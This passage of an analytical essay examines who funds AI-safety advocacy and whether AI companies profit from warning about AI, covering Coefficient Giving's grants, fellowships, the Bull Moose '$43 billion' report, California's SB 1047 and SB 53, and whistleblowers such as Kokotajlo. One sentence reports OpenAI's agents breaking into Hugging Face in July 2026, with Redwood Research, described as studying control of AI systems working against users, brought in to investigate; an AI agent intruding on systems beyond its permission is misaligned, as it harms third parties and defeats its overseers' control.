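Politico made the first big attempt to trace this money in its 2023 investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It drew on grant records, fellows' biographies, interviews and a few internal documents, and found that Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit whose first fellows Open Philanthropy had backed with nearly $3 million.

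Horizon fellows worked on AI or biosecurity in the offices of all three senators who were leading AI legislation with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer. Another fellow came directly from OpenAI to work for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license advanced AI. Open Philanthropy had also given $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), $15.5 million to the RAND Corporation in the spring of 2023, and $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety.

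A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay for fellows in government, and other groups, such as the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also do so. But Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called Open Philanthropy's funding of fellows a conflict of interest, because the funder had links to OpenAI and Anthropic and the fellows could help write laws affecting both companies. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics office, thought that routing the money through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide its source. He compared it to a hypothetical case in which a pro-Israel lobby paid for foreign policy experts in Congress through a supposedly separate foundation.

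Those named denied that the money bought influence. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or steer them to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman said it took no active part in choosing fellows and funded many people who did not share its worries about catastrophe. RAND and CSET said donors had no control over their findings. The Center for a New American Security, another grantee, said it took no institutional positions. Senators' offices said their own staff supervised the fellows. They would probably all have said these things whether or not they were true, so the documents deserve more weight.

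Two of the documents are awkward for the network. In a description of the fellowship last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also welcomed ideological diversity and required no particular worldview, and Horizon's later page did not include the wording about shared interests. The earlier wording is fair evidence that the funder wanted people who shared its interests, at least at the start. The other document is an April 2023 email in which Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, circulated a detailed plan for licensing AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff, and asked the email's recipients to keep it and his name off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said the plan was not final.

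Open Philanthropy had made its $5.5 million grant for RAND's work on AI in the same month. Alstott and RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, were already prominent in effective altruism and did not need a grant to start worrying about AI, although the timing is suggestive. Politico found nobody who changed position after being paid. Its evidence fits much better with the idea that the money helped people who already held a view to reach legislators. After Alstott testified in September 2023, Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who wanted Congress to deal with bias and misinformation, complained that her side could not match this organisation or money.

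The theory that the network was working for Anthropic does not easily explain why Matheny recommended licensing to Congress while he sat on the trust that helps govern the company. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had publicly opposed licensing in June, saying that it "looks like picking winners".

Outsiders could find most of what Politico described. Horizon named the fellows and their placements on its website, and Politico could look up the large grants. Horizon did not answer when asked how much of its current budget came from Open Philanthropy, and Open Philanthropy would not say what it had spent on the fellows since the first grant. Those refusals and Alstott's request for secrecy are the closest the story comes to showing concealment.

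### Coefficient's grants since then

Coefficient has grown a great deal since Politico's investigation. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that Coefficient directed more than $1 billion in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Coefficient expects to give $2 billion in 2026.

Much of this money has nothing to do with AI. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that about half of the 2026 total goes to health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. One GiveWell grant of $276 million paid for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and GiveWell's *Footnotes for "Our Largest Grant To Date"* attributes $212.2 million of it to Coefficient. This supports Zachary Robinson's claim that global health gets more of the movement's money than AI does, at least for one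 large funder in one year. Coefficient has called the increase for GiveWell a one-off.

The AI grants are still large enough to determine which organisations exist. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their users, received $36,566,000 from Coefficient in November 2025. When OpenAI's agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood and METR to investigate. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that this infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

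In the same interview, Berger said Coefficient had taken an interest in AI about ten years earlier because it looked like "a low probability, but a really big outcome". Coefficient was funding AI safety before there was an AI boom to profit from, so commercial gain is unlikely to have been its original motive. But because Coefficient is willing to fund work on unlikely disasters, the number of people it pays to study AI catastrophe is weak evidence of how likely the catastrophe is.

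Transformer, a publication about AI, provides a small test of whether Coefficient's grantees defer to their funder. It says in its articles that Coefficient is its main funder. In *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, it reported an accusation by Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, that Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests and so refuses to fund her group. The article also warned of groupthink among safety organisations that share Anthropic's worldview. A publication afraid of its funder would probably have left out Elmore's accusation. The article doesn't show how Transformer would treat a finding that AI is safe.

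### Journalists, clergy and video makers

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, also pays for reporters at other news organizations. *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile article in The Dossier, a newsletter that campaigns against AI safety groups, lists Bloomberg, NBC News, The Guardian, TIME and the Los Angeles Times among the places where Tarbell fellows have worked, some for up to two years. A significant part of Tarbell's money comes from Coefficient. Tarbell's policy, which Transformer quotes, rules out contributions from frontier AI developers and personal donations from their employees.

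The funding is published, but readers of a news story will learn of it only if the newsroom discloses it there. It is harder to tell whether the funding alters the coverage. A good test would compare fellows' stories with those of colleagues on the same beat, or with what the fellows wrote before Tarbell paid them, and a list of newsrooms doesn't allow either comparison. The fellowship surely increases the amount of reporting on AI, and if it attracts applicants who are already worried, the extra reporting will lean towards worry even if each story is accurate.

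The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, runs a Digital Media Accelerator that funds online creators who make videos about AI risk. It also invites religious organisations to apply for grants of $30,000 to $300,000 for projects on the race to build human-level AI. The Dossier's *The Missionaries of AI Doom* names a Buddhist initiative, a Nigerian religious coalition and a Muslim-Christian coalition among the recipients.

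The institute's largest known gift was cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, in 2021, although the Dossier, a newsletter, says that effective altruists bankroll the institute. The Dossier has better evidence for what it says about a letter on AI that two evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, sent to President Trump in May 2025. The institute's representatives distributed the letter to journalists, and days later its president, Max Tegmark, shared a panel with Moore at a conference that the institute sponsored. Churchgoers who read about the letter might not have known, as those journalists did, that the institute was promoting it. None of this shows that Moore or Rodriguez took up the cause for money. The Dossier says that the programme pays clergy "as long as" they adopt an agenda, but any funder does this when it invites applications for a stated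 purpose.

The Dossier makes a more serious charge against a group called Humans First. According to its *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, two employees of the Center for AI Safety, Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, incorporated the group to appeal to conservatives and did not advertise where they worked. Coefficient has given the center more than $12 million. If the account is accurate, this case comes closer than the others to deceiving the audience, because the group's appeal depended on conservatives believing that fellow conservatives ran it. The founders' names were in an incorporation record, so the tie was discoverable, but few supporters look up a campaign's paperwork. The newsletter's coverage is plainly hostile to everyone involved, and a fair verdict would need the founders' side.

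### METR's finances and the donors' shares

Critics on the right quickly cited METR as an example of people being paid to raise alarm. METR reportedly received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 and later secured about $71 million in commitments within six months. Comparing these figures directly would exaggerate its growth, because a commitment can cover several years of spending. For example, in October 2024, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced a commitment of about $17 million from a group of donors. That is more than the contributions reported for all of 2024, so at least part of it must fall outside that year's figure.

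METR names many of its donors on its website but not how much each gave, so readers cannot check the $71 million there. The donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, people at the trading firm Jane Street, and pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's, whose individual donors are not published. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, although it uses significant free access to their models. It now also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, had earlier described a rule that allowed some of them.

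The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman made a more searching criticism of such groups in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026). He criticises the AI Evaluator Forum, twelve research organisations that want AI companies to admit "meaningfully independent" evaluators. He argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that help to start the evaluators, and that staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Page Hedley, who runs an evaluator called Guidelight, previously worked for OpenAI, CSET and Longview. Bak-Coleman asks how we would feel about an environmental watchdog with the same links to BP and Shell.

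Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn did invest in Anthropic, through a $124 million funding round that Tallinn led in 2021. Tallinn is also the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have led to donations to METR. Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic. After FTX collapsed, its stake sold for $884 million, which went towards repaying customers, according to Fortune (2025). That stake therefore no longer gives anyone in the movement a financial interest in Anthropic.

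Moskovitz told Politico in 2023 that any returns from Anthropic would go to his philanthropic work, and Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* reports that he and Tuna moved a $500 million stake into a non-profit vehicle in 2025. Bak-Coleman expects this reply and finds it inadequate. He has a point, because although the transfer means Moskovitz won't get richer if Anthropic does well, his charities will still have more to give away. TNW adds that a fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for checking AI companies, perhaps just when the checks were most needed.

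This incentive is almost the opposite of the one Sacks and the September campaigners alleged. A foundation that owns Anthropic shares has a financial reason to prefer gentle evaluations of Anthropic, and none to pay for claims that Anthropic's products are dangerous, unless the resulting rules would hurt Anthropic's rivals more. Bak-Coleman doesn't report any evaluator softening a finding, and says his concern is the structure and how the public will see it. The Hugging Face investigation concerned OpenAI, so it can't settle the matter. A better test would be how a group with money from Anthropic's investors handles a damaging discovery about Anthropic.

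### How $1 billion became $43 billion

In November 2025, Sacks accused a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" of manufacturing public distrust of AI, citing the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt's maps of AI safety organisations, Fortune (2025) reported. *The $43 Billion Machine*, a 2026 report by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, says that a small group of donors and people linked to Anthropic has already "deployed" $5.9 billion and publicly committed another $37.8 billion.

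About two-thirds of the $5.9 billion is Coefficient's grants, which the group puts at $3.9 billion. They pay for mosquito nets and better conditions for farm animals as well as AI policy. Another $611 million is political giving by a group of donors that includes Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn who invests in AI and writes optimistically about it. The summary does not break down the remaining $1.4 billion or so. In the press release, *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence*, Buzzetti rounds the total to $6 billion and says that it all supported "Democrats and left-wing causes". That description does not fit the grants for mosquito nets, which help prevent malaria.

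The Bull Moose Project's $37.8 billion figure is an estimate of money that nobody has yet given. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. In March 2026, Transformer estimated each pledge at roughly $5.4 billion, using Anthropic's $380 billion valuation and a Forbes estimate that each co-founder owned about 1.8% of the company. Seven pledges of $5.4 billion total $37.8 billion. Without the rounding, the total would be $38.3 billion, so the Bull Moose Project probably took its figure from this calculation or one just like it.

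Estimates of the Anthropic co-founders' wealth change with the company's share price. In January, Fortune (2026) published Forbes estimates of $3.7 billion for each co-founder. By November, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion.

| Basis for the estimate | Each co-founder's wealth | 80% of all seven fortunes |
|---|---|---|
| Forbes estimates, January 2026 | $3.7 billion | $20.7 billion |
| 1.8% of $380 billion | $6.8 billion | $38.3 billion |
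| 1.8% of $1.5 trillion | $27 billion | $151 billion |

The last row is too high if new shares have reduced the founders' percentages. Even so, the "machine" could have grown several times over within a year without any donations. The founders haven't promised the money to politics or AI safety, and some of it may go to GiveWell's health charities. Donors tied to the AI industry also support other causes. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had given about $40 million to farm animal welfare that year.

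The Bull Moose Project is also inconsistent about its most quotable statistic. Its summary gives 99.8% as the share of the $611 million that went to Democrats, while its press release gives 99.8% as the Democratic share of donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees, a different group of people. Public records could mislead here in any case. Bankman-Fried, whom the summary lists among the funders, told an interviewer in 2022 that he had given Republicans about as much as Democrats, but through channels that hid his name.

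Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* applies the same kind of scrutiny to the Bull Moose Project, which shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute. Trump's former chief of staff oversees the institute, and Trump gave it $1 million. These ties don't make the Bull Moose Project's arithmetic wrong, but the New York Post presented the totals alongside a quotation from the head of Build American AI, an industry-backed campaign group, without telling readers who funds him.

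DataRepublican mapped the effective altruism network. The essay announcing the map contains no funding totals. According to the essay, effective altruists want to control both AI development and AI safety, and would regard circular funding between the two as a success, but it cites no grant agreement or donor statement that says so. Such a map can show that two organisations share a funder, but someone would have to read their correspondence to find out whether the funder told either of them what to say.

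### What OpenAI's subpoenas established

OpenAI could legally demand some of that correspondence. In 2025 it was defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk over its plan to restructure, and it suspected that Musk or another rival was funding its critics. In October, NBC News reported that OpenAI had used subpoenas to demand documents from at least seven non-profits, including the Future of Life Institute; the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies; and Encode, which had supported California's new AI safety law.

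Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that a sheriff's deputy brought the legal papers to his home while he was having dinner, and that OpenAI wanted his private messages about the California law. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side of the case, and that it was reasonable to ask who was behind it. That question was fair, because Musk was both a litigant and a competitor, and secret payments from him would have mattered to anyone weighing the critics' testimony. It is harder to see why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages about a state law to find out whether Musk was funding Encode.

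Encode and the Midas Project both denied that Musk funded them, and OpenAI published nothing that autumn to contradict them. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, but the institute announced the donation at the time. The public therefore learned little from the subpoenas about who funds OpenAI's critics. The subpoenas did show that answering a funding inquiry can be expensive for a small organisation, whatever the inquiry finds.

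### Political money on both sides

The AI industry's supporters have also spent heavily on politics. Their best-known vehicle, the super PAC Leading the Future, raised $125 million in 2025, according to Pixel Envy. Its contributors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the AI company Perplexity. Super PACs must report their donors, so these ties are public. They also give readers a reason to reconsider Marc Andreessen's 2023 essay about bootleggers, since his own firm now pays to elect politicians who favor light regulation of an industry it invests in.

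Meta set up two committees of its own in 2025. One is for California and is called Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, whose first four initials spell "Meta". The other, the American Technology Excellence Project, is national and concentrates on state elections. Meta's ties to both are also public, but a voter who sees an advertisement from the second committee can't tell from its name that Meta is behind it.

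Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safety rules. Public First was aiming to raise at least $50 million, and as a 501(c)(4) it does not have to disclose where the rest comes from. Anthropic's employees have given a further $401,250 to four such candidates, according to federal records compiled by Transformer. One of the four, Alex Bores, had sponsored New York's AI safety bill well before this money arrived, so the donations can hardly explain his position. Donors on both sides seem mostly to look for politicians who already agree with them. Large super PACs may also discourage other politicians from speaking at all, but campaign-finance records cannot show whether this happens.

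Build American AI, which Leading the Future runs, launched a $10 million campaign for a single national AI policy. Marketing agencies working for it have offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video warning about China's technological rise. Taylor Lorenz learned of the offers when one of the agencies, SM4, tried to recruit her, and she reported them in Wired. An SM4 staff member said that the aim was to shift public debate subtly. Leading the Future's link to Build American AI was public, but American election rules do not generally require influencers to disclose that a political group paid for a post. Unless a creator disclosed the payment, viewers would have taken the video for the creator's own opinion.

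The agency's offers are the most direct evidence among these cases of a payer trying to decide what someone else says. The agency supplied the message as well as the money, whereas Horizon, Tarbell and the Future of Life Institute mainly chose people or projects to support. Lorenz's report documents offers, and some creators who accepted may already have been worried about China. The same questions apply to the Future of Life Institute's payments to video makers, namely whether the institute approves scripts and whether viewers learn from each video who paid for it.

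## Whether AI companies gain from warning about AI

Grant records and campaign filings show who pays other people to speak, but the heads of AI companies have a direct financial interest, because a law about AI can change what their companies earn. Sacks's 2025 charge that Anthropic was frightening people in order to capture regulation depends on the assumption that a company can profit from fear, which it might do in several ways.

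### How a warning could pay

The simplest way an AI company could gain from warning about AI is advertising, which doesn't depend on a new law. A company that says its model might help someone build a biological weapon is also saying that the model is very capable, which may impress customers and investors.

A law that costs every firm about the same to obey could help large companies. Suppose compliance costs each developer $5 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, and 25% for a start-up that earns $20 million. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made this argument in a letter to Senator Scott Wiener opposing SB 1047, his California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. The firm wrote that big software companies have "armies of lawyers", while start-ups would have to hire expensive outside counsel.

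Rules could also favour companies that keep their models on their own servers, because they can switch a model off or watch how people use it. A company that lets anyone download its model can't do this. Meta, which was then giving its models away, complained that SB 1047 put "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

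The economist Bruce Yandle devised the model of bootleggers and Baptists that Marc Andreessen later applied to AI. Yandle joined a US government council in 1976 to review proposed regulations, and was surprised that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules. *Bootleggers and Baptists*, his 1983 account of that experience, explains why with the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. These laws please Baptists and also shut down the bootleggers' legal competition.

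Sixteen years later, Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* added a way to spot the bootleggers by reading the details of the rule. Bootleggers want a ban on Sunday sales but would not support a ban on Sunday drinking. His worst example from the 1970s was an American law that required costly scrubbers on every new coal-fired power plant, even those that burned clean coal. Eastern producers of dirty coal welcomed the law. His other warning signs include rules that dictate a particular technology or are stricter for newcomers than for existing firms.

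### What experts feared in 2024

In January and February 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts about regulatory capture for their paper *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* The experts were current and former congressional staff, academics, think tank researchers and grantmakers, mostly American. The team did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways industry can influence policy, and asked which mattered most and what was missing.

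Experts in 15 interviews named agenda-setting, which means steering the problems and solutions that officials consider. Thirteen named advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners. Ten named academic capture, in which companies shape research through funding and access to computing power, and nine named withholding information or releasing it selectively. These figures count the interviews that mentioned each channel and don't measure how much influence passes through it. The table may also have prompted some answers.

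Most interviewees feared that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of them doubted it was happening. One reasoned that AI developers had no commercial success to protect yet, which is no longer true. The other thought that regulatory barriers hardly matter when the billion-dollar cost of a training run already keeps small firms out.

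The sample was small and not random, and the United States had no law on general-purpose AI in force at the time. The lead author was also a fellow at RAND, which had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, so an accuser could raise the usual objection about funding. Still, the people sampled followed AI lobbying professionally, and they were worried about the opposite of what Sacks alleges. Wei and colleagues also note that many companies that support regulation in public support it much less in private, and that some corporate accusations of capture seem to serve the accuser's interests.

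### What the companies did when offered a law

The advertising theory and the capture theory predict different conduct. If a company warns about AI to impress investors, headlines are enough, and it should resist any law that costs it money. If it warns to handicap its rivals, it should welcome a law, particularly one that covers small firms or restricts open models. But a company that believes its own warnings should also welcome a law, so support for regulation alone can't show whether a company is greedy or sincere. It helps to look at whom the law burdens, as Yandle would.

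Two California bills offer tests of whether AI companies gain from warning about AI. SB 1047 would have let the state penalise developers of models costing more than $100 million to train if their precautions against catastrophe fell short. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed its successor, SB 53, which mostly requires companies to publish their safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents.

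| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Federal rules and the debate of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked California to accept EU or federal commitments instead | Prefers federal rules; Altman backed the call to slow down |
| Anthropic | Benefits "likely outweigh its costs", after amendments | Endorsed | Prefers federal rules; wants mandatory testing and a speed limit on self-improving AI |
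| Google | Opposed unless amended | Not named in the official summary of positions | Hassabis has called for slower development |
| Meta | "Significant concerns" | "A positive step", after signing | Against blanket limits on open models |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Objected to states taking the lead | Wants Washington to govern the AI market |
| Size threshold | $100 million to train a model | $500 million in yearly revenue for the full duties | Sacks says Anthropic's lobbyists want one that covers small firms |

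Most of the large companies did not act as if they expected to profit from regulation. Andreessen Horowitz and Garry Tan's Y Combinator portrayed SB 1047 as a ploy by market leaders to keep out competition, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. At that point, no big technology company had publicly supported the bill, and Google, Meta and IBM had all objected to it. When OpenAI also opposed it, the LessWrong post *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* reasonably asked whether critics would retract their claim that the bill would give OpenAI a permanent monopoly. A company can misjudge its own interests, but nearly all of them are unlikely to have missed that a law was written for their benefit.

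OpenAI's record fits the advertising theory better. Altman had asked Congress for regulation in 2023. In August 2024, OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that national security and competitiveness required federal rules, and listed three bills in Congress that it supported. As the letter describes them, one backed a federal AI safety institute, one widened access to research computing and one paid for AI education. None of these purposes would place a duty on OpenAI. A year later, Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked California on OpenAI's behalf to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a US agency. OpenAI had just signed such an agreement and announced that it would sign the code. This looks like ordinary lobbying for lighter rules, especially since OpenAI also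 asked the state to exempt smaller developers, which a company trying to burden start-ups with paperwork would not do.

Anthropic is the harder case because it did support both bills in the end. Anthropic (2024) wrote in its letter on SB 1047 that the bill would affect "larger entities like Anthropic" while largely exempting smaller ones. It still judged the bill probably worth having, though it was "not certain of this". When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic (2025) praised the exemptions for start-ups. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), records that legislators had raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the full duties fall on about five to eight companies. Under such a threshold, the start-up in the earlier example would spend little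 or nothing on compliance, while Anthropic would bear the full cost. If Anthropic's lobbyists are now asking Congress for a low threshold, as Sacks says, they are contradicting what the company published in 2024 and 2025.

Rules that apply above a fixed size threshold can come to cover small firms over time. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the computing power used to train AI models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer using a tenth of a fixed computing threshold would cross it in about 20 months. SB 53 sets a computing threshold of 10^26 operations, but a developer that crosses it with less than $500 million in revenue only has to publish a shorter report and meet a few other duties, such as reporting incidents. A state agency must also recommend changes to the law's definitions every year.

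Anthropic has acted in its own interest, though not in the way Sacks describes. In 2024 it lobbied to soften SB 1047, objecting to a new state regulator and to enforcement before any harm had occurred. Legislators removed the regulator from the bill and narrowed the enforcement. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after amendments dropped mandatory independent audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. It gave up little by supporting such a mild law, so the endorsement is only modest evidence of sincerity. Most of the experts in the 17 interviews had feared weak rules shaped by the companies being regulated.

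The best commercial explanation for Anthropic's support of SB 53 is that the law would raise its large rivals' costs more than its own. Anthropic said that the law would make its existing practices standard and create "a level playing field". Suppose a full safety programme costs $40 million a year, and Anthropic already spends $38 million on one while a competitor spends $10 million. A law requiring the full programme would cost Anthropic another $2 million a year and the competitor another $30 million. This motive was described in general terms in one of the 17 interviews. But an honest company losing ground because it took more care would want the same law. Anthropic's support for duties beyond its current practice is better evidence of honesty, and it did say that developers should have to give more detail about their tests and that regulators should be able to update the rules.

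Trade associations also make it harder to tell where a company stands. Transformer found that every major AI company, including Anthropic, was either lobbying against SB 1047 directly or belonged to a group that was. Members may not agree with everything their association does, but their fees help pay for it.

Nearly everyone in the table says the federal government should regulate AI, but they disagree about what should happen until it does. Industry Insider — California reported that Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs warned of "a patchwork of 50 compliance regimes" that start-ups could not afford. Anthropic agreed that federal rules would be better but said in both years that the danger was too urgent to leave until Congress acted. Federal pre-emption, meaning a national law that overrides state ones, would spare small firms the patchwork. But if Congress cancelled the state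 laws without setting a national standard, the largest firms would be freed from those laws too.

### Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026, about two months before Anthropic sold shares to the public. His accusers took the timing as evidence of a hidden motive. The Dossier wrote that Amodei and Altman wanted a duopoly, that compliance costs would shut out smaller competitors, and that companies that had raced ahead without rules now wanted to "pull the ladder up behind them". It also reported that Vice President JD Vance had suggested the campaign might be a Trojan horse for the leading companies.

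The claim that AI companies gain from warning about AI has some merit. A slowdown that binds every company tends to keep the leading ones ahead, and Anthropic was among them. A company about to sell shares also benefits if investors think its products are powerful enough to need restraint.

But a chief executive who cared only about the share price had good reason to keep quiet. Curi and Caputo reported that Trump's allies had chosen Amodei as the face of AI "doomerism", and called this a worry for investors ahead of the sale. Months earlier, when Anthropic's staff asked about a meeting with the president, White House officials had advised against it because, one said, "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump. Amodei's essay came later, so it did not create the hostility, but he published it knowing that the administration already disliked him. The government can do great damage to an AI company.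 In 2026, whatever its reasons, it issued an export-control directive to suspend all access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to a notice on the company's website.

Anthropic's high valuation in the sale shows that the warnings did not ruin the company, but nobody can observe what investors would have paid if Amodei had said nothing. Knowing that price would not reveal what he believes either, because he may think both that AI is dangerous and that saying so is good for Anthropic. Anthropic's future conduct could be better evidence, for instance whether it supports a limit that would make it lose its lead, or one that applies to it before it applies to competitors.

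### What the accusers stand to gain

The Dossier quotes Nvidia's Jensen Huang calling the campaign to slow AI "made up" nonsense. A slowdown would probably delay orders from all of Nvidia's biggest customers at once. Nvidia also benefits when many firms build and run their own AI, which openly released models make easier. According to the Dossier, Nvidia and Palantir joined Microsoft, Meta, IBM and others in urging Congress not to impose blanket restrictions on such models. Huang's reassurance therefore deserves as much skepticism as a warning from someone who gains by warning.

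Andreessen Horowitz disclosed in its letter on SB 1047 that it had more than $35 billion in committed capital and that its funds held stakes in nearly 100 AI developers. A law that raised those developers' costs would lower the value of its investments. Transformer reported that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator also owned stakes in OpenAI, so both would have profited from any monopoly the bill gave the market leaders. Their opposition suggests that they did not expect such a monopoly, or that they expected to lose more on their other companies than they would gain from it.

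Some of the investors' claims were themselves alarmist. Y Combinator organised a letter from start-ups saying that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called this "categorically false" and a scare tactic. The bill did require developers to certify their risk assessments under penalty of perjury, and Andreessen Horowitz argued that executives might face charges for leaving out some dire possibility. But the firm also accepted in its letter that perjury requires a willful act by someone who knows the facts, and on that reading, failing to foresee misuse would not be a crime.

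Opponents of regulation also have sincere allies, as Yandle's model predicts. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) told Wiener that they supported responsible development but feared that SB 1047 would harm the open-source community. Hugging Face is a business, but Mozilla and EleutherAI have defended open software and open research for reasons that have little to do with investors' returns. A later review of Yandle's theory, *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), found that the moral arguments that succeed can vary dramatically between administrations. Under Trump, the most successful argument has been that America must beat China. Many people who make it are sincere, and it also suits companies that want to avoid regulation.

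### People with nothing to sell

The commercial accusation applies to people who own or run AI companies, and many of those who warn about AI do neither. SB 1047's supporters included the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the youth group Encode Justice (Fortune, 2024). Bengio is a university professor, so he would gain no customers from a law that raised start-ups' costs. Hinton used to work at Google, and if he still owns shares in it, a bill that Google opposed would, if anything, have cost him money. Some campaigners want to stop the development of more powerful models altogether, which would wipe out much of the AI companies' value.

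Some people have roles both inside and outside AI companies. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and backed SB 1047, was also an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI. Yann LeCun, who opposed the bill, was a distinguished academic and Meta's chief AI scientist. A listener would want to know about both roles in each case. Garry Tan, whose firm was lobbying against the bill, did not look for such distinctions when he was shown a list of its supporters with ties to effective altruism. He replied, "EA just doing EA things."

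## What insiders gave up to speak, and whether they were coordinated

Some people who warn about AI used to work for the companies that build it, and gave up a job or money to speak. Their supporters treat this as proof that the warnings are honest. Their critics reply that the sacrifices were small, or that other people organized the warnings.

### What a sacrifice can prove

A sacrifice is good evidence of a belief if people without the belief would rarely make it. Someone who pretends to fear AI for money will not usually give up more than the pretence earns. So a researcher who gives up $1 million to issue a warning is probably sincere, unless she expects to get about as much back in donations, speaking fees or a better job. The evidence depends on the net loss she expected when she decided to speak. Any attention she expected counts as a gain, since some people want it more than money.

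Sincerity does not make a speaker right. In 2011 Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired New York transit worker, spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements announcing that Judgement Day would come on 21 May. He clearly meant it, but he had no way of knowing what would happen that day. Employees of AI companies are better placed to know than he was. A resignation is a reason to believe that they are reporting honestly, but how much we can learn about the danger from their reports depends on what they saw.

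### Hinton and Kokotajlo

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies most modern AI, announced in May 2023 that he had left Google after about ten years. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, and added that the company had acted very responsibly. He probably gave up little money, since he was 75 and gave his age as one reason for retiring, and Google had paid $44 million a decade earlier for the small company he ran with two students. He also gained a far larger audience. It was probably harder for him to say that part of him regretted his life's work, which few scientists would do for publicity. People listen to Hinton mainly because of his expertise, but Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, thinks he is wrong.

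Daniel Kokotajlo took a larger financial risk. According to the encyclopedia entry *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*, he worked in OpenAI's governance division from 2022 and, when he resigned in 2024, refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. Employees who refused stood to lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that his was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. After the terms became public that May, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity, so he may have lost nothing. But he could not have counted on that when he refused, and his willingness to lose the money shows his sincerity.

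Kokotajlo now has a career that depends partly on people taking AI risk seriously, which he did not have when he turned down OpenAI's terms. He leads the AI Futures Project, the non-profit that published *AI 2027*, and has testified before the Senate. EA Crux Project's *AI Futures Project* says that the organisation relies on donations and grants, including $80,000 from Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. That grant is small compared with the $1.7 million, and it went to the organisation. A listener can therefore treat his refusal in 2024 as strong evidence that he was sincere then, and still take his present job into account when he speaks today.

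In June 2024, Kokotajlo and other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies in an open letter to respect a "right to warn" the public. Some signatories have continued their careers. AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, notes that Neel Nanda still runs a research team at Google DeepMind and that Jacob Hilton, formerly of OpenAI, now directs the Alignment Research Center.

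### What Coxon lost and gained

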